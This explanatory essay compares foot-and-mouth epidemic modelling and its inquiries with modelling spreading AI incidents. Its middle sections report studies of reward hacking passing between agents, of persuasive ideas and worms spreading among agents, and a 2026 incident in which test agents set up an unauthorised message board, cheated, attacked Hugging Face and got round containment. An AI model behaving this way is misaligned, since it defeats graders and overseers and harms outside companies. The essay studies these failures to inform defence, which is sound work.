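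The department often said that it was "following the science". Anderson thought this was largely true, but criticised the department for publishing its risk assessments only at certain points, while the Scottish government published every assessment behind its key decisions. Publishing assessments lets outside scientists look for mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that vets had found every infected farm.

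The Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright had some of the country's leading experts on the disease, but it was also under investigation as a possible source of the leak that started the outbreak. It told Anderson that this had reduced its part in decisions, especially early on. The department therefore had less of the institute's help when it most needed it, although giving the institute a full role would have created an obvious conflict of interest.

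Anderson was most critical of the data. Staff worked with incompatible computer systems and incomplete or inaccurate livestock records, which wasted time and caused mistakes. Although officials created new committees much sooner, the department did not expect to replace these systems fully until 2011, nine years after the Royal Society said that useful modelling required good data.

The success of 2007 is also limited evidence of what would happen in a large epidemic. The outbreak started in an area with few livestock, and a farmer called a vet before the disease had spread through markets. Anderson wanted the department to check whether its plans and staffing could cope with a larger outbreak. He made 26 recommendations, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the foot and mouth disease 2007 review*.

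### The 2025 outbreaks in Europe

Germany confirmed foot-and-mouth in a herd of water buffalo near Berlin in January 2025, its first outbreak since 1988, and found no other infected herd. Hungary and Slovakia had 11 infected farms between them in March and April, several with large cattle herds.

All three countries killed the infected herds and restricted movements around them. European law sets minimum radii of three and ten kilometres for the restricted zones, so officials could impose the zones without waiting for a forecast. So few farms were infected that vets could investigate each one, which had become impossible in the worst-hit parts of Britain by mid-March 2001.

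Hungary and Slovakia also used emergency vaccination, but to reduce the spread of virus until slaughter teams could kill the vaccinated animals. The Royal Society had instead recommended a vaccinate-to-live policy in 2002. The economic argument against letting vaccinated animals live had weakened since 2001 but had not disappeared, because a country regains its trading status sooner if it kills them.

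### General rules for government models

The British government's general rules for models came from a failed rail franchise competition. In 2012 the government cancelled the award of a major franchise after officials found errors in the calculations behind the competition. The Treasury then reviewed the models used across government, and in 2015 it published the *Aqua Book*, its guidance on producing reliable analysis.

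The 2015 edition divided the work among different people: a commissioner explains what decision the analysis must support, an analyst carries it out, and an assurer checks that the analyst has tested it properly. The guidance also distinguished verification, which checks whether a model does the calculations its designers intended, from validation, which checks whether it is suitable for its purpose. A program could therefore pass verification and still be unsuitable for deciding whether to order a contiguous cull, for example because it assumes the wrong latent period.

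The amount of checking was meant to depend on what was at stake. If a decision was too urgent for full checks, the analyst had to tell the commissioner what remained untested. The Imperial chart of 29 March 2001 would not have met this standard, because it showed three policies but not how much the results depended on uncertain assumptions.

No one clearly held the role of assurer in 2001, when modellers dominated King's Science Group. Appointing an assurer would have made one person responsible for asking what evidence could show that the cull was unnecessary, though it would not have settled the scientific dispute.

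### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found similar weaknesses in a much larger emergency. In her first report, in July 2024, she concluded that ministers had not received a wide enough range of scientific opinion before the pandemic and had not challenged the advice they did receive. She recommended regular use of "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for faults in plans and advice.

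Her second report, in November 2025, covered political decisions during the pandemic and described the response as "too little, too late". She found that the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, had given good advice very quickly, but that ministers had not told it clearly what they were trying to achieve.

Modellers need clear aims because the best policy depends on what it is meant to minimise. At the Foundation for Science and Technology's discussion, a participant said the government had chosen the 24/48-hour policy in 2001 because models predicted it would minimise the number of animals killed. That aim leaves out the losses to tourism, which were larger than those to farming. Anderson had recommended in 2002 that the government state which wider effects it had measured and taken into account.

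Hallett also relied on a model for her most widely reported finding, that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week earlier, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths (48%) in England in the first wave. An earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives, because infections were growing quickly. But the estimate depends on how much of the later fall in infections was due to the lockdown rather than to people who had already begun to stay at home. Researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how many farms the contiguous cull saved.

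## Modelling an AI incident that spreads

In the 2001 models, each case was an infected farm, which infected other farms at a rate that fell with distance. Modelling an AI incident the same way requires deciding what counts as a case, how one case causes another and how long a case goes unnoticed. The answers vary with the kind of incident, and many incidents don't spread at all.

### Three kinds of spread

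An intruder who takes over one computer may find passwords or network connections there that lead to others. A model of this spread can treat each computer as the 2001 models treated each farm.

Unwanted behaviour can also pass between AI agents when one agent reads another's messages, code or notes and copies what it finds. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) count sessions instead of models. A session is one run of an agent, with its own instructions and history, and the same model can behave well in one session and badly in another.

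A wave of cases can also come from many attackers using the same newly found flaw in popular software. Their victims may have no connection with one another.

| | Compromise moving between systems | Behaviour passing between agents | Many attackers using one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A computer, account or online service | An agent session | A system with the unrepaired flaw |
| Route | Stolen passwords, network connections | Messages, shared files, shared memory | Knowledge of the flaw, and tools for exploiting it |
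| Delay before detection | From the break-in to the first alert that someone follows up | From the first copied act until someone reads the agents' logs | From the first attack until a victim or researcher identifies the flaw |
| Containment action | Isolate systems, revoke passwords | Pause sessions, clear shared memory, warn other agents | Repair the software or switch off the faulty feature |

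Such models don't apply to AI incidents in which one case doesn't cause the next, even if the harm is grave. For example, a chatbot may give a user dangerous medical advice, or a lender's model may turn down thousands of applicants because of their race. The models also don't apply when a company sends all its customers a faulty update. Every copy fails because of the update, so isolating the first to fail would not protect the others.

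Investigators may not be able to tell from the case count alone whether a fault is spreading between systems or reaching each one from a common source. If 10 customers install a faulty update on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday, reports double daily, as they might in an epidemic. A modeller who estimated a reproduction number (R) from those reports would recommend isolating every system connected to a failed one, when the remedy is to withdraw the update. Investigators therefore need to check whether the later cases had any contact with the earlier ones.

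Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), draws a similar distinction for AI agents. (He is not the Iain Anderson who led the foot-and-mouth inquiries.) Agents may pick up bad behaviour from one another, or something in their shared environment, such as a common code base, may trigger it in each agent separately.

### How isolation time changes R

Suppose that each compromised system leads to 0.5 new compromises per hour until defenders isolate it. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

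R = new compromises per hour × hours until isolation

If defenders isolate each compromised system after four hours, R is 2 and the outbreak grows. If they isolate it after 1.5 hours, R is 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with ten systems dies out after reaching about 40 in total. R is 1 at two hours, so the outbreak shrinks only if isolation is faster than that.

The number of known cases can at first be far below the true number. If each newly compromised system starts spreading the compromise at once, and defenders isolate the first system after four hours, the intruder will by then control about six others on average. With isolation after 1.5 hours, the average is about one.

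A few missed systems can also keep an incident spreading despite a fast response. Suppose defenders isolate 90% of compromised systems after one hour but take 30 hours to find the rest. The average time to isolation is 3.9 hours, so R is still almost 2. The Settle outbreak of 2001 began similarly, with an infected flock that went unnoticed for more than two months.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the true rate is 0.8 per hour, isolation after 1.5 hours gives an R of 1.2 and does not stop the growth. If the rate is 0.5 but an intruder needs an hour on each new system before moving on, the same isolation time leaves only half an hour for spread, and R falls to 0.25. That hour corresponds to the latent period, which the foot-and-mouth modellers disagreed about.

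*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the calculation into more parts:

R = contacts per hour × active hours × chance of delivery × chance of success × chance that the effect persists

With ten contacts per hour, four active hours and chances of 50%, 20% and 50%, R is again 2. Because the terms multiply, halving any of them halves R, so defenders can look for the one that is easiest to change. Restricting messages lowers the contact rate. Quarantining whatever carries the infection lowers the chance of delivery, and treating incoming text as data instead of instructions lowers the chance of success. Start-up settings that an agent can't alter lower the chance that the effect persists. Detecting the infection and revoking passwords shorten the active time.

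Another model shows how large an outbreak could become. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that agents are linked at random and that a compromise crosses each link with the same probability. If an outbreak takes off, the share of agents it reaches, S, satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

An outbreak with an R of 2 reaches 80% of the agents, and one with an R of 1.1 reaches 18%. If R is below 1, the outbreak reaches only a handful. Using a mixture of AI models can lower R, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. Dividing the agents into unconnected groups limits the damage even if R stays the same. With ten equal groups, an outbreak with an R of 2 that starts in one group reaches 8% of all the agents instead of 80%.

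### From distance to connections

The transmission kernel has no direct equivalent in an AI incident, because an agent in London can read a message from Sydney as easily as one from next door. Spread depends instead on what two systems share. A modeller could replace the kernel with a list of link types, such as a shared password, shared memory or an ordinary message, and estimate the chance of transmission across each. The result would resemble InterSpread more than the Cambridge-Edinburgh model.

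*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines AI trading systems, including one with a forum where every agent reads every post, so each agent has all the others as neighbours. Making each agent ten times harder to mislead would therefore be cancelled out if the forum also became ten times larger. Even with the most resistant model in the comparison, an incident would pass the threshold for growth in a forum of more than ten agents.

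Other links are unintended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for running and testing agents. In one, two supposedly separate environments could pass data to each other over a default network, while in another the network settings blocked this. An organisation's own diagram of which agents can communicate may therefore be wrong, much as the 2001 models' lists of neighbouring farms were, and an incident model based on that diagram would contain the same mistake.

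The closest equivalent to a contiguous farm is a system that shares a password or a writable file store with a compromised system. Defenders could isolate all such systems without waiting for evidence of a break-in. As with the contiguous cull, most of the systems they isolate may not have been compromised.

### Cheating that passes between agents

The most thorough experiments on spread between agents concern reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and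 Vaid registered the predictions in advance.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The experiment closest to an epidemic used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and saw what its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether that work had passed. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 that always submitted honest work. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated. Three rounds later, 30% did, although only 12% did in networks where the honest agents posted warnings.

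Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Contagion may not explain the whole gap, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random after the start, and a problem that tempted many agents in one network would also have produced clusters of cheating. The smaller experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

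The 2001 models assumed that the risks from all infectious farms nearby add up, and those experiments also test that assumption. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, cheated in 17% of cases with no accepted cheat in view and 58% with one, so the first cheat halved the share of agents that stayed honest, from 83% to 42%. If two more cheats had each halved that share again, 89% of agents would have cheated with three in view, but only 68% did. A model that added up exposures would therefore overestimate the spread among agents with many connections.

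An agent's work can remain infectious after a reviewer detects the cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

How long the behaviour lasted depended on what the agents could remember. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

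Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the large networks used a single OpenAI model. Other models behaved very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all 84.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found similarly wide differences in another set of models. They trained some agents to cheat and showed their work to others. When shown ten examples from one of these agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and got a chance to revise its work, it cheated in about a quarter of cases. An R measured on one model, or on first attempts only, could be badly wrong for another system.

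Hu and colleagues also derived an equivalent of R, which they call the propagation factor:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples an agent reads, θ is its chance of cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of passing the tests when none is. With invented values of k = 5, θ = 5% and u = 50%, R is 0.5. If harder problems cut u to 20%, R rises to 1.25. R rises because honest successes become rarer and cheats make up a larger share of the examples, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

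The experiments were consistent with this. On hard problems, cheating grew along some chains of agents even after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive. Having a separate AI system review the code removed most cheats, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, which is the same kind of harm as culling animals on healthy farms.

### Other models of spread between agents

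Wu and colleagues separate the chance that an agent starts misbehaving unprompted from the chance that it copies misbehaviour. Even a tiny chance of unprompted misbehaviour can matter. If it happens once in 100,000 decisions, and a company's agents make a million decisions a day, at least one agent will almost certainly start misbehaving unprompted that day.

To measure copying, Wu and colleagues gave four AI systems 20 tasks that another agent had apparently begun in a harmful way, and told them to continue. The systems took the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. They were also more likely to continue harmful work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. Each test covered only one handover, so the results don't show that a chain would sustain itself. To estimate R, the researchers would also need to know how many other agents each one contacts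 before someone stops it.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested long chains of transmission between AI agents. They used ideas designed to persuade an agent to pass them on, and erased each agent's conversation between meetings, leaving only its saved files. If an infected agent converts a share p of the agents it meets, it must meet more than 1/p agents for the idea to spread. In one set of tests, p was 55% for agents that had saved the idea in their core instructions, so meeting two others would be enough. For agents that had saved it elsewhere, p was 17%, so they would need to meet six.

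The numbers make these ideas look more dangerous than they were. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, some models resisted them completely, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The methods used to spread the ideas failed in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. They also found that an idea could keep spreading while its content changed, so a filter that matches the original wording might miss later versions.

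Infected agents differ widely in how many others they infect. In the simulated outbreaks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early on passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. But 53% of all infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone would leave only about 37% infecting nobody, since every infection after the first has one source and the average over a whole outbreak is about 1. Isolating the best-connected agents first should therefore limit the spread much more than isolating the same number at random.

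Cleaned agents can sometimes be infected again, and *AgentWorm* (2026) projects what happens when they can. It assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and for the most compliant model it puts the chance of infection at 84%. By its formula, 58% of agents would still be infected in the long run even if defenders cleaned half of the infected ones every cycle. This is a projection, not an observed outbreak. In 2001, slaughter removed a farm from the epidemic, whereas a restored system can be infected again unless defenders have also closed the route that the infection used.

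### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 had features of all three kinds of spread. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in environments meant to be separate, and the agents used shared internal software to set up an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 used it during the week the investigation covered, mostly to help one another cheat on the tests. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After one agent found a way to extract files from the company's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

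Detection was far slower than the spread. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents first left one another messages in May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier version of the board, but they decided the test run did not need to stop. The agents set up the new board on 8 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and containment began the next day. The time to isolation, to use the earlier example's term, was 12 days, although the behaviour gained dozens of participants in an afternoon.

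An R calculated from these figures would be unreliable, because nobody knows how many agents caught the behaviour from others. Will Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. But some agents gave their peers' involvement as a reason to continue the attack. If half the participants would have misbehaved anyway, counting them all as infections would exaggerate R, and with it the benefit of cutting agents off from one another.

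### Many attackers using one flaw

When many attackers use the same flaw, the outcome depends on how quickly people repair the software compared with how quickly attackers exploit it. R is usually the wrong quantity to estimate, because isolating one victim limits the damage there but doesn't protect the next.

Suppose that attackers break into 1% of the remaining vulnerable systems each day, while owners repair 10%. The attackers eventually reach 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the initially vulnerable systems. If they speed up to 5% a day, their share rises to 33%. Doubling the repair rate then lowers it to 20%.

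In *SoK*, a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make attacks cheaper, increase the number of attackers and leave defenders less time to respond. All three would raise the attackers' rate. AI could also help defenders find and repair flaws faster, so a forecast needs estimates of both the attackers' and the defenders' rates.

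### Where the comparison with farms fails

The farm list used in 2001 had many errors, but nobody has even a flawed census of AI agents. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records, so even a single organisation may not know what AI it is running. Without a total count, a modeller can't tell whether new cases are falling because containment is working or because the outbreak has few systems left to reach.

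Inside one well-run company, though, the data could be much better than in 2001. Vets could only estimate when a farm caught the disease, whereas computer logs can record an agent's actions to the second. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Comparable data from many organisations would be harder to get. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of incident information as the second most important priority in AI security.

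Identical copies are a more basic problem for the mathematics. The stochastic models of 2001 made a separate random draw for each infection. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of following a harmful message. If the chances are independent, one agent follows it on average, and the probability that ten or more do is negligible. If all 100 are copies that react identically, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them follow it. A model with independent draws would miss this worst case. Will Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a monitor of the same kind might fail along with them.

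Attackers and capable agents can also change their methods in response to containment. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and tightened the restrictions that day and the next. By 8 July agents had found a different way to leave messages. Data from before a containment action may therefore be of little use for estimating R afterwards, and a forecast that assumes a fixed rate of spread will tend to overstate the action's effect.

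Suspending AI agents is easier to justify than slaughtering animals because it can be reversed. A company that suspends 1,000 agents and finds that 950 were behaving normally can restart them. It can also suspend some groups of agents before others and compare the results. But suspending a service can do lasting harm if a hospital depends on it, and wiping a system may destroy evidence of how the incident began. Restarting too early is also risky. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

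## Testing a model within hours

During a fast-moving AI incident, a team might produce its first forecast within an hour and have to recommend a containment action soon afterwards. It can't show in that time that its model is sound, but it can look for particular faults, some of which take only minutes to find. The table lists seven checks in a workable order. The times are rough estimates for a team that has a small model and prepared its programs and data connections beforehand. Checks marked "published" follow practices in the sources discussed below. The order, the times and anything marked "2001" are inferences, mostly from what went wrong in the foot-and-mouth epidemic.

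| Check | Rough time | Error it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover known parameters from simulated data | 30 minutes | Coding mistakes, or quantities that the data can't determine | Published |
| 2. Beat a naive forecast | 10 minutes | Detail that adds no accuracy | Published |
| 3. Seal short-range forecasts and score them | 10 minutes, then a few hours' wait | Wrong growth rates and overconfidence | 2001 |
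| 4. Correct recent counts for reporting delay | 30 minutes | False growth or false decline | Published |
| 5. Vary the assumptions that could reverse the ranking of actions | One to three hours | Advice that depends on a guess | Published; 2001 for which assumptions to vary |
| 6. Have a second team build an independent model | Four hours to a day | Mistakes in the first model's structure | Published |
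| 7. Have field staff challenge the mechanism | One hour | A wrong route of spread | Published, and 2001 |

The second team needs the longest, so it should start at once and work alongside the others.

### Simulated data and naive forecasts

A quick way to find a fault in a program is to give it a problem with a known answer. For example, the team can simulate an outbreak with an R of 1.5 and check whether its fitting program recovers that value from the simulated cases. It should repeat this about 100 times. If the program's ranges are supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, about 90 of them should contain 1.5. If only 60 do, the program is overconfident. *Simulation-based validation of a method to detect changes in SARS-CoV-2 reinfection risk* tested a method for detecting whether people had become more likely to catch Covid twice this way. The researchers used South African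 case numbers to simulate an epidemic with no missed infections and no deaths.

This check can't reveal a wrong assumption if the simulator and the fitting program share it. A foot-and-mouth model with a latent period of five days could recover its own parameters perfectly even if real farms became infectious after one day.

For the second check, the team compares its model with a simple rule, such as predicting as many reports in the next hour as in the last. *Semiquantitative Decision Tools for FMD Emergency Vaccination* (Willeberg, AlKhamis and colleagues, 2017) describes a slightly more elaborate benchmark for foot-and-mouth, which uses the number of cases in the first 14 days to judge how large the epidemic might become. Such comparisons help the team avoid being misled by figures that sound impressive but mean little. In the 2008 accuracy study, for example, a prediction that every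 farm would escape was right more often than the model.

Extra detail can also make a forecast less stable. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with a more complex one. Reasonable changes to the complex model's extra parameters produced very different epidemics, and the paper concludes that such models add little for setting policy. A naive rule can't predict what an action will do, so a model that forecasts less accurately than one may still be useful for comparing actions, but the team should find out why it did worse before relying on it.

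### Sealed forecasts

A sealed forecast is one that the team writes down, with a range and a time, and gives to someone outside the team before the data arrive. The forecast should be for something the team will be able to count, such as the reports due in the next hour. Suppose the team issues ten hourly forecasts, each with an 80% range. About eight of the ranges should contain the actual number. If the ranges were right, four or fewer hits would happen less than 1% of the time, assuming that the errors were independent. (Errors in consecutive hours often aren't, so this overstates the evidence a little.)

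The case for sealing forecasts comes from 2001, when a sealed record would have made it harder for ministers to pick out the best one afterwards. Scoring need not take much staff time. *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection* describes a free system that automatically downloaded English health service data every day, fitted the recent trend and looked for departures from it.

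Sealed forecasts normally test a model only under the policy in force. But if an organisation suspends some groups of agents before others, the team can also seal a forecast of how the groups will differ, which would test its claim about the effect of suspension.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Suppose an intruder takes over 10 systems in the first hour, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. New compromises peak at 80 in the fourth hour, then fall by 20 an hour. Responders report a quarter of each hour's compromises one hour later, another quarter after two hours and the remaining half after three. The table shows the position at the end of hour 7.

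| Hour | New compromises | Reports received in that hour | That hour's compromises reported so far | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 | 40 | 55 | 10 | 40 |
| 7 | 20 | 65 | 0 | None possible |

New compromises have already fallen by three-quarters, but hourly reports have risen from 20 to 65. An official who looks only at the reports wrongly concludes that the incident is still growing.

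Investigators can use computer logs to sort the cases by the hour of compromise instead. But the raw counts then run 80, 30, 10 and 0, which greatly exaggerates the decline because most reports from the latest hours have yet to arrive. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes the same downward bias in disease data. Statisticians correct it by estimating the missing reports, which they call nowcasting. In its simplest form:

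estimated compromises = reports so far / share normally reported by now

For hour 5 this gives 30 / 0.5, or 60, and for hour 6 it gives 10 / 0.25, or 40.

The team can test the correction against the reports from hour 8. If it is right, responders will report the remaining 30 compromises from hour 5, another ten from hour 6, and a quarter of those from hour 7. The total should be 45 to 50 if hour 7 had between 20 and 40 compromises. A naive forecast would be 65 assuming reports stayed level, or 77 assuming they grew by the same percentage as in the last hour. Responders report 45, so one hour of data is enough to favour the corrected model.

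The estimate for the latest hours is rough. With 40 compromises in hour 6, the number reported within an hour could vary by chance from about 5 to 15, so the corrected estimate could range from 20 to 60. A change in the reporting delay causes a worse error. If responders sped up and reported half of hour 6's compromises within an hour, the old formula would turn 20 reports into an estimate of 80 and hide the decline. The late March 2001 change in how vets confirmed cases may have had a similar effect. The correction also doesn't account for cases that nobody reports.

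*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) has already applied these methods to computer security. But *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), which studied breaches from 2018 to 2023, measured the delays in months. An organisation would need records of its own alerts to correct a count from the last few hours.

### Why early growth can fit models that disagree

The early case curve mostly reveals how fast an incident is growing. Growth is the sum of several processes, and different combinations can produce the same total. Suppose that a compromise spreads between systems by stolen passwords and by messages, while responders isolate compromised systems at a steady rate:

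growth per hour = spread by passwords + spread by messages − isolation

In one model these are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, and in another they are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.15. Both give growth of 0.25 per hour, so the number of compromised systems doubles in just under three hours. The two models' case curves are identical until someone acts. The table shows how many systems each model predicts will be compromised after ten hours, starting from 100.

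| Action | Spread mostly by passwords | Spread mostly by messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reset all passwords | 60 | 450 |
| Block messages | 450 | 60 |

Tracing a few cases would help to choose between these models, while more hours of case counts would not. The first model implies that 75% of compromises came through passwords, and the second implies 25%. If investigators traced ten cases and found that seven came through passwords, the odds in favour of the first model would rise by a factor of 81. That assumes accurate tracing, which overworked vets could not always manage in 2001.

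Real epidemics have the same problem. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, ran a Covid model under different assumptions about the virus. Several versions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions, but their estimates of how many people had caught the virus or become immune differed widely. A policy that depended on immunity could therefore look good in one version and bad in another, and nobody could tell from the hospital figures which version was right.

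In the fifth check, the team looks for such reversals by listing its uncertain inputs, rerunning the model with a plausible low and high value for each, and noting whether the best action changes. With ten inputs, this takes 20 runs of a deterministic model, whereas trying every combination of low and high values takes 1,024. Changing one input at a time can miss a reversal that happens only when two inputs change together, so the team should also try a few of the most likely pairs. The dispute over the 2001 cull suggests starting with how soon a new case becomes infectious, how many hidden cases there are, and how quickly staff can carry out each action.

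Tests should also vary the aim of the cull. *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks* used 740,000 simulations to compare rings of different sizes around infected farms in four British counties. In Devon, with capacity to cull 100 farms a day, a half-kilometre ring minimised the number of animals killed, but a five-kilometre ring minimised the length of the epidemic. In Cumbria, with the same capacity, a two-kilometre ring minimised the number of animals killed. So a national rule could be wrong for one county even if every parameter in the model were right.

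### Ranking policies as the 2001 data accumulated

The best evidence that early models can guide decisions comes from *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* (William Probert and colleagues, 2018), which reconstructs what a team could have known each week during the 2001 epidemic and Japan's 2010 outbreak in Miyazaki. Probert and colleagues fitted a farm-level model to each outbreak using only the cases confirmed by each date, and estimated which farms had undetected infections. They then simulated up to seven policies from that date onwards and ranked them by total animals culled. They repeated this with parameters estimated from the whole outbreak to see whether hindsight changed the ranking.

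The model's early forecasts of the epidemic's size were very poor. With one week of British data, it predicted that an epidemic controlled by vaccination would be about ten times as large as it predicted with all the data. Its ranking of control measures settled much sooner. From 26 March 2001, five weeks into the epidemic, the rankings with and without hindsight were nearly the same. Vaccination always ranked first, and from 19 March, four days before the government's decision, the contiguous cull consistently ranked second.

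The results for 5 March show why it is risky to act on the first ranking. Four policies then had overlapping forecasts, including one that culled only infected premises and dangerous contacts. A minister could reasonably have chosen that policy as the least drastic, but with hindsight the model ranked it far below the other three. By 12 March the comparison was much clearer. Probert and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better estimates of where the hidden infections were, rather than of how easily the disease spread. For example, the model had at first placed undetected infections in the north of Scotland.

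This study supports ranking actions early, but not the conclusion that the contiguous cull was right. Both rankings came from the same model, so the test shows how soon that model gave its final ranking, which could still be wrong. The simulations assumed that farms became infectious exactly four days after infection and that vets culled neighbouring farms two days after a case was confirmed. Both assumptions favour the cull, and in practice vets often took longer than two days. The ranking also counted vaccinated cattle as saved, although King had said in 2001 that they would eventually have to be killed.

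Five weeks is also a long time in an AI incident. The simulations assumed nine days between infection and report, so the ranking settled after about four of these periods and more than 500 confirmed cases. If reports in an AI incident took about two hours, four periods would last roughly eight hours. This is only an inference, but it suggests that a team should expect its first few rankings to change and put early effort into finding hidden cases.

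### A second model and a challenge from the field

Varying the inputs of one model doesn't show what a different kind of model would predict. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* acknowledges this limitation in its results, which all came from a single model. In 2001 the government had several models. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* describes three of them as competing scientific opinions, each with its own preferred control strategies. Those differences were easy to overlook because results from all three supported some pre-emptive culling.

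During the Covid pandemic, modelling groups reviewed one another's work more routinely. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* describes rapid peer review of the methods and data that groups presented to SPI-M, the government's committee of epidemic modellers. In the United States, *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years* combined several models to estimate the effects of a vaccination programme. These examples show that governments can organise such comparisons during an epidemic, but not that the comparisons improved decisions.

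*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends using several models for AI risk. It argues that agreement among the models on which action works best may matter more than agreement on the amount of harm.

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose each of two models has a 20% chance of ranking the actions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if the errors come from the same faulty log, both could be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. In an AI incident, the second team should work from the raw logs instead of the first team's cleaned data. An AI system could write the second program in minutes, but it should not be the system that wrote the first program or any system involved in the incident.

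Field staff can notice a different kind of error. *A simulation modelling toolkit for organising outpatient dialysis services* describes a model that its developers could not properly test against data in the Covid pandemic, because they were forecasting conditions with no precedent. They asked clinicians, managers and data specialists to review successive versions instead. In 2001, vets could have reviewed the foot-and-mouth models in the same way and challenged their assumptions about whether people and vehicles carried the disease onto farms or animals caught it across a fence.

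Experience can mislead too, and the ministry's early reassurances were badly wrong. The meeting should therefore produce testable claims. For example, if an engineer doubts that passwords are the main route, the next step is to trace ten cases.

### What the Covid code check established

The most famous check of an emergency model was of its code, not its assumptions. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial published projections of up to half a million British deaths from Covid if the government did nothing. Lockdown followed soon afterwards, but the group did not immediately release its code. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, later reran the simulations for Codecheck, a project he had co-founded to test whether the code behind scientific papers reproduces the published results.

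According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen reproduced the main findings using a reworked version of the program, and most of his numbers differed from the originals by less than 5%. This was good evidence against the suspicion that the results came from a broken program. But Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his check could not show that the assumptions were right.

*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, a study by researchers in Edinburgh, also reproduced the March projections, but concluded that the program would have forecast the epidemic well if the modellers had assumed a higher initial R. To use invented numbers, one case leads to about 98 cases in the fifth round of infection if R is 2.5, and to 243 if R is 3. A correct program would produce either figure, depending on the R entered. Imperial's headline, *BMJ study confirms Imperial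 COVID-19 projections*, is therefore too generous.

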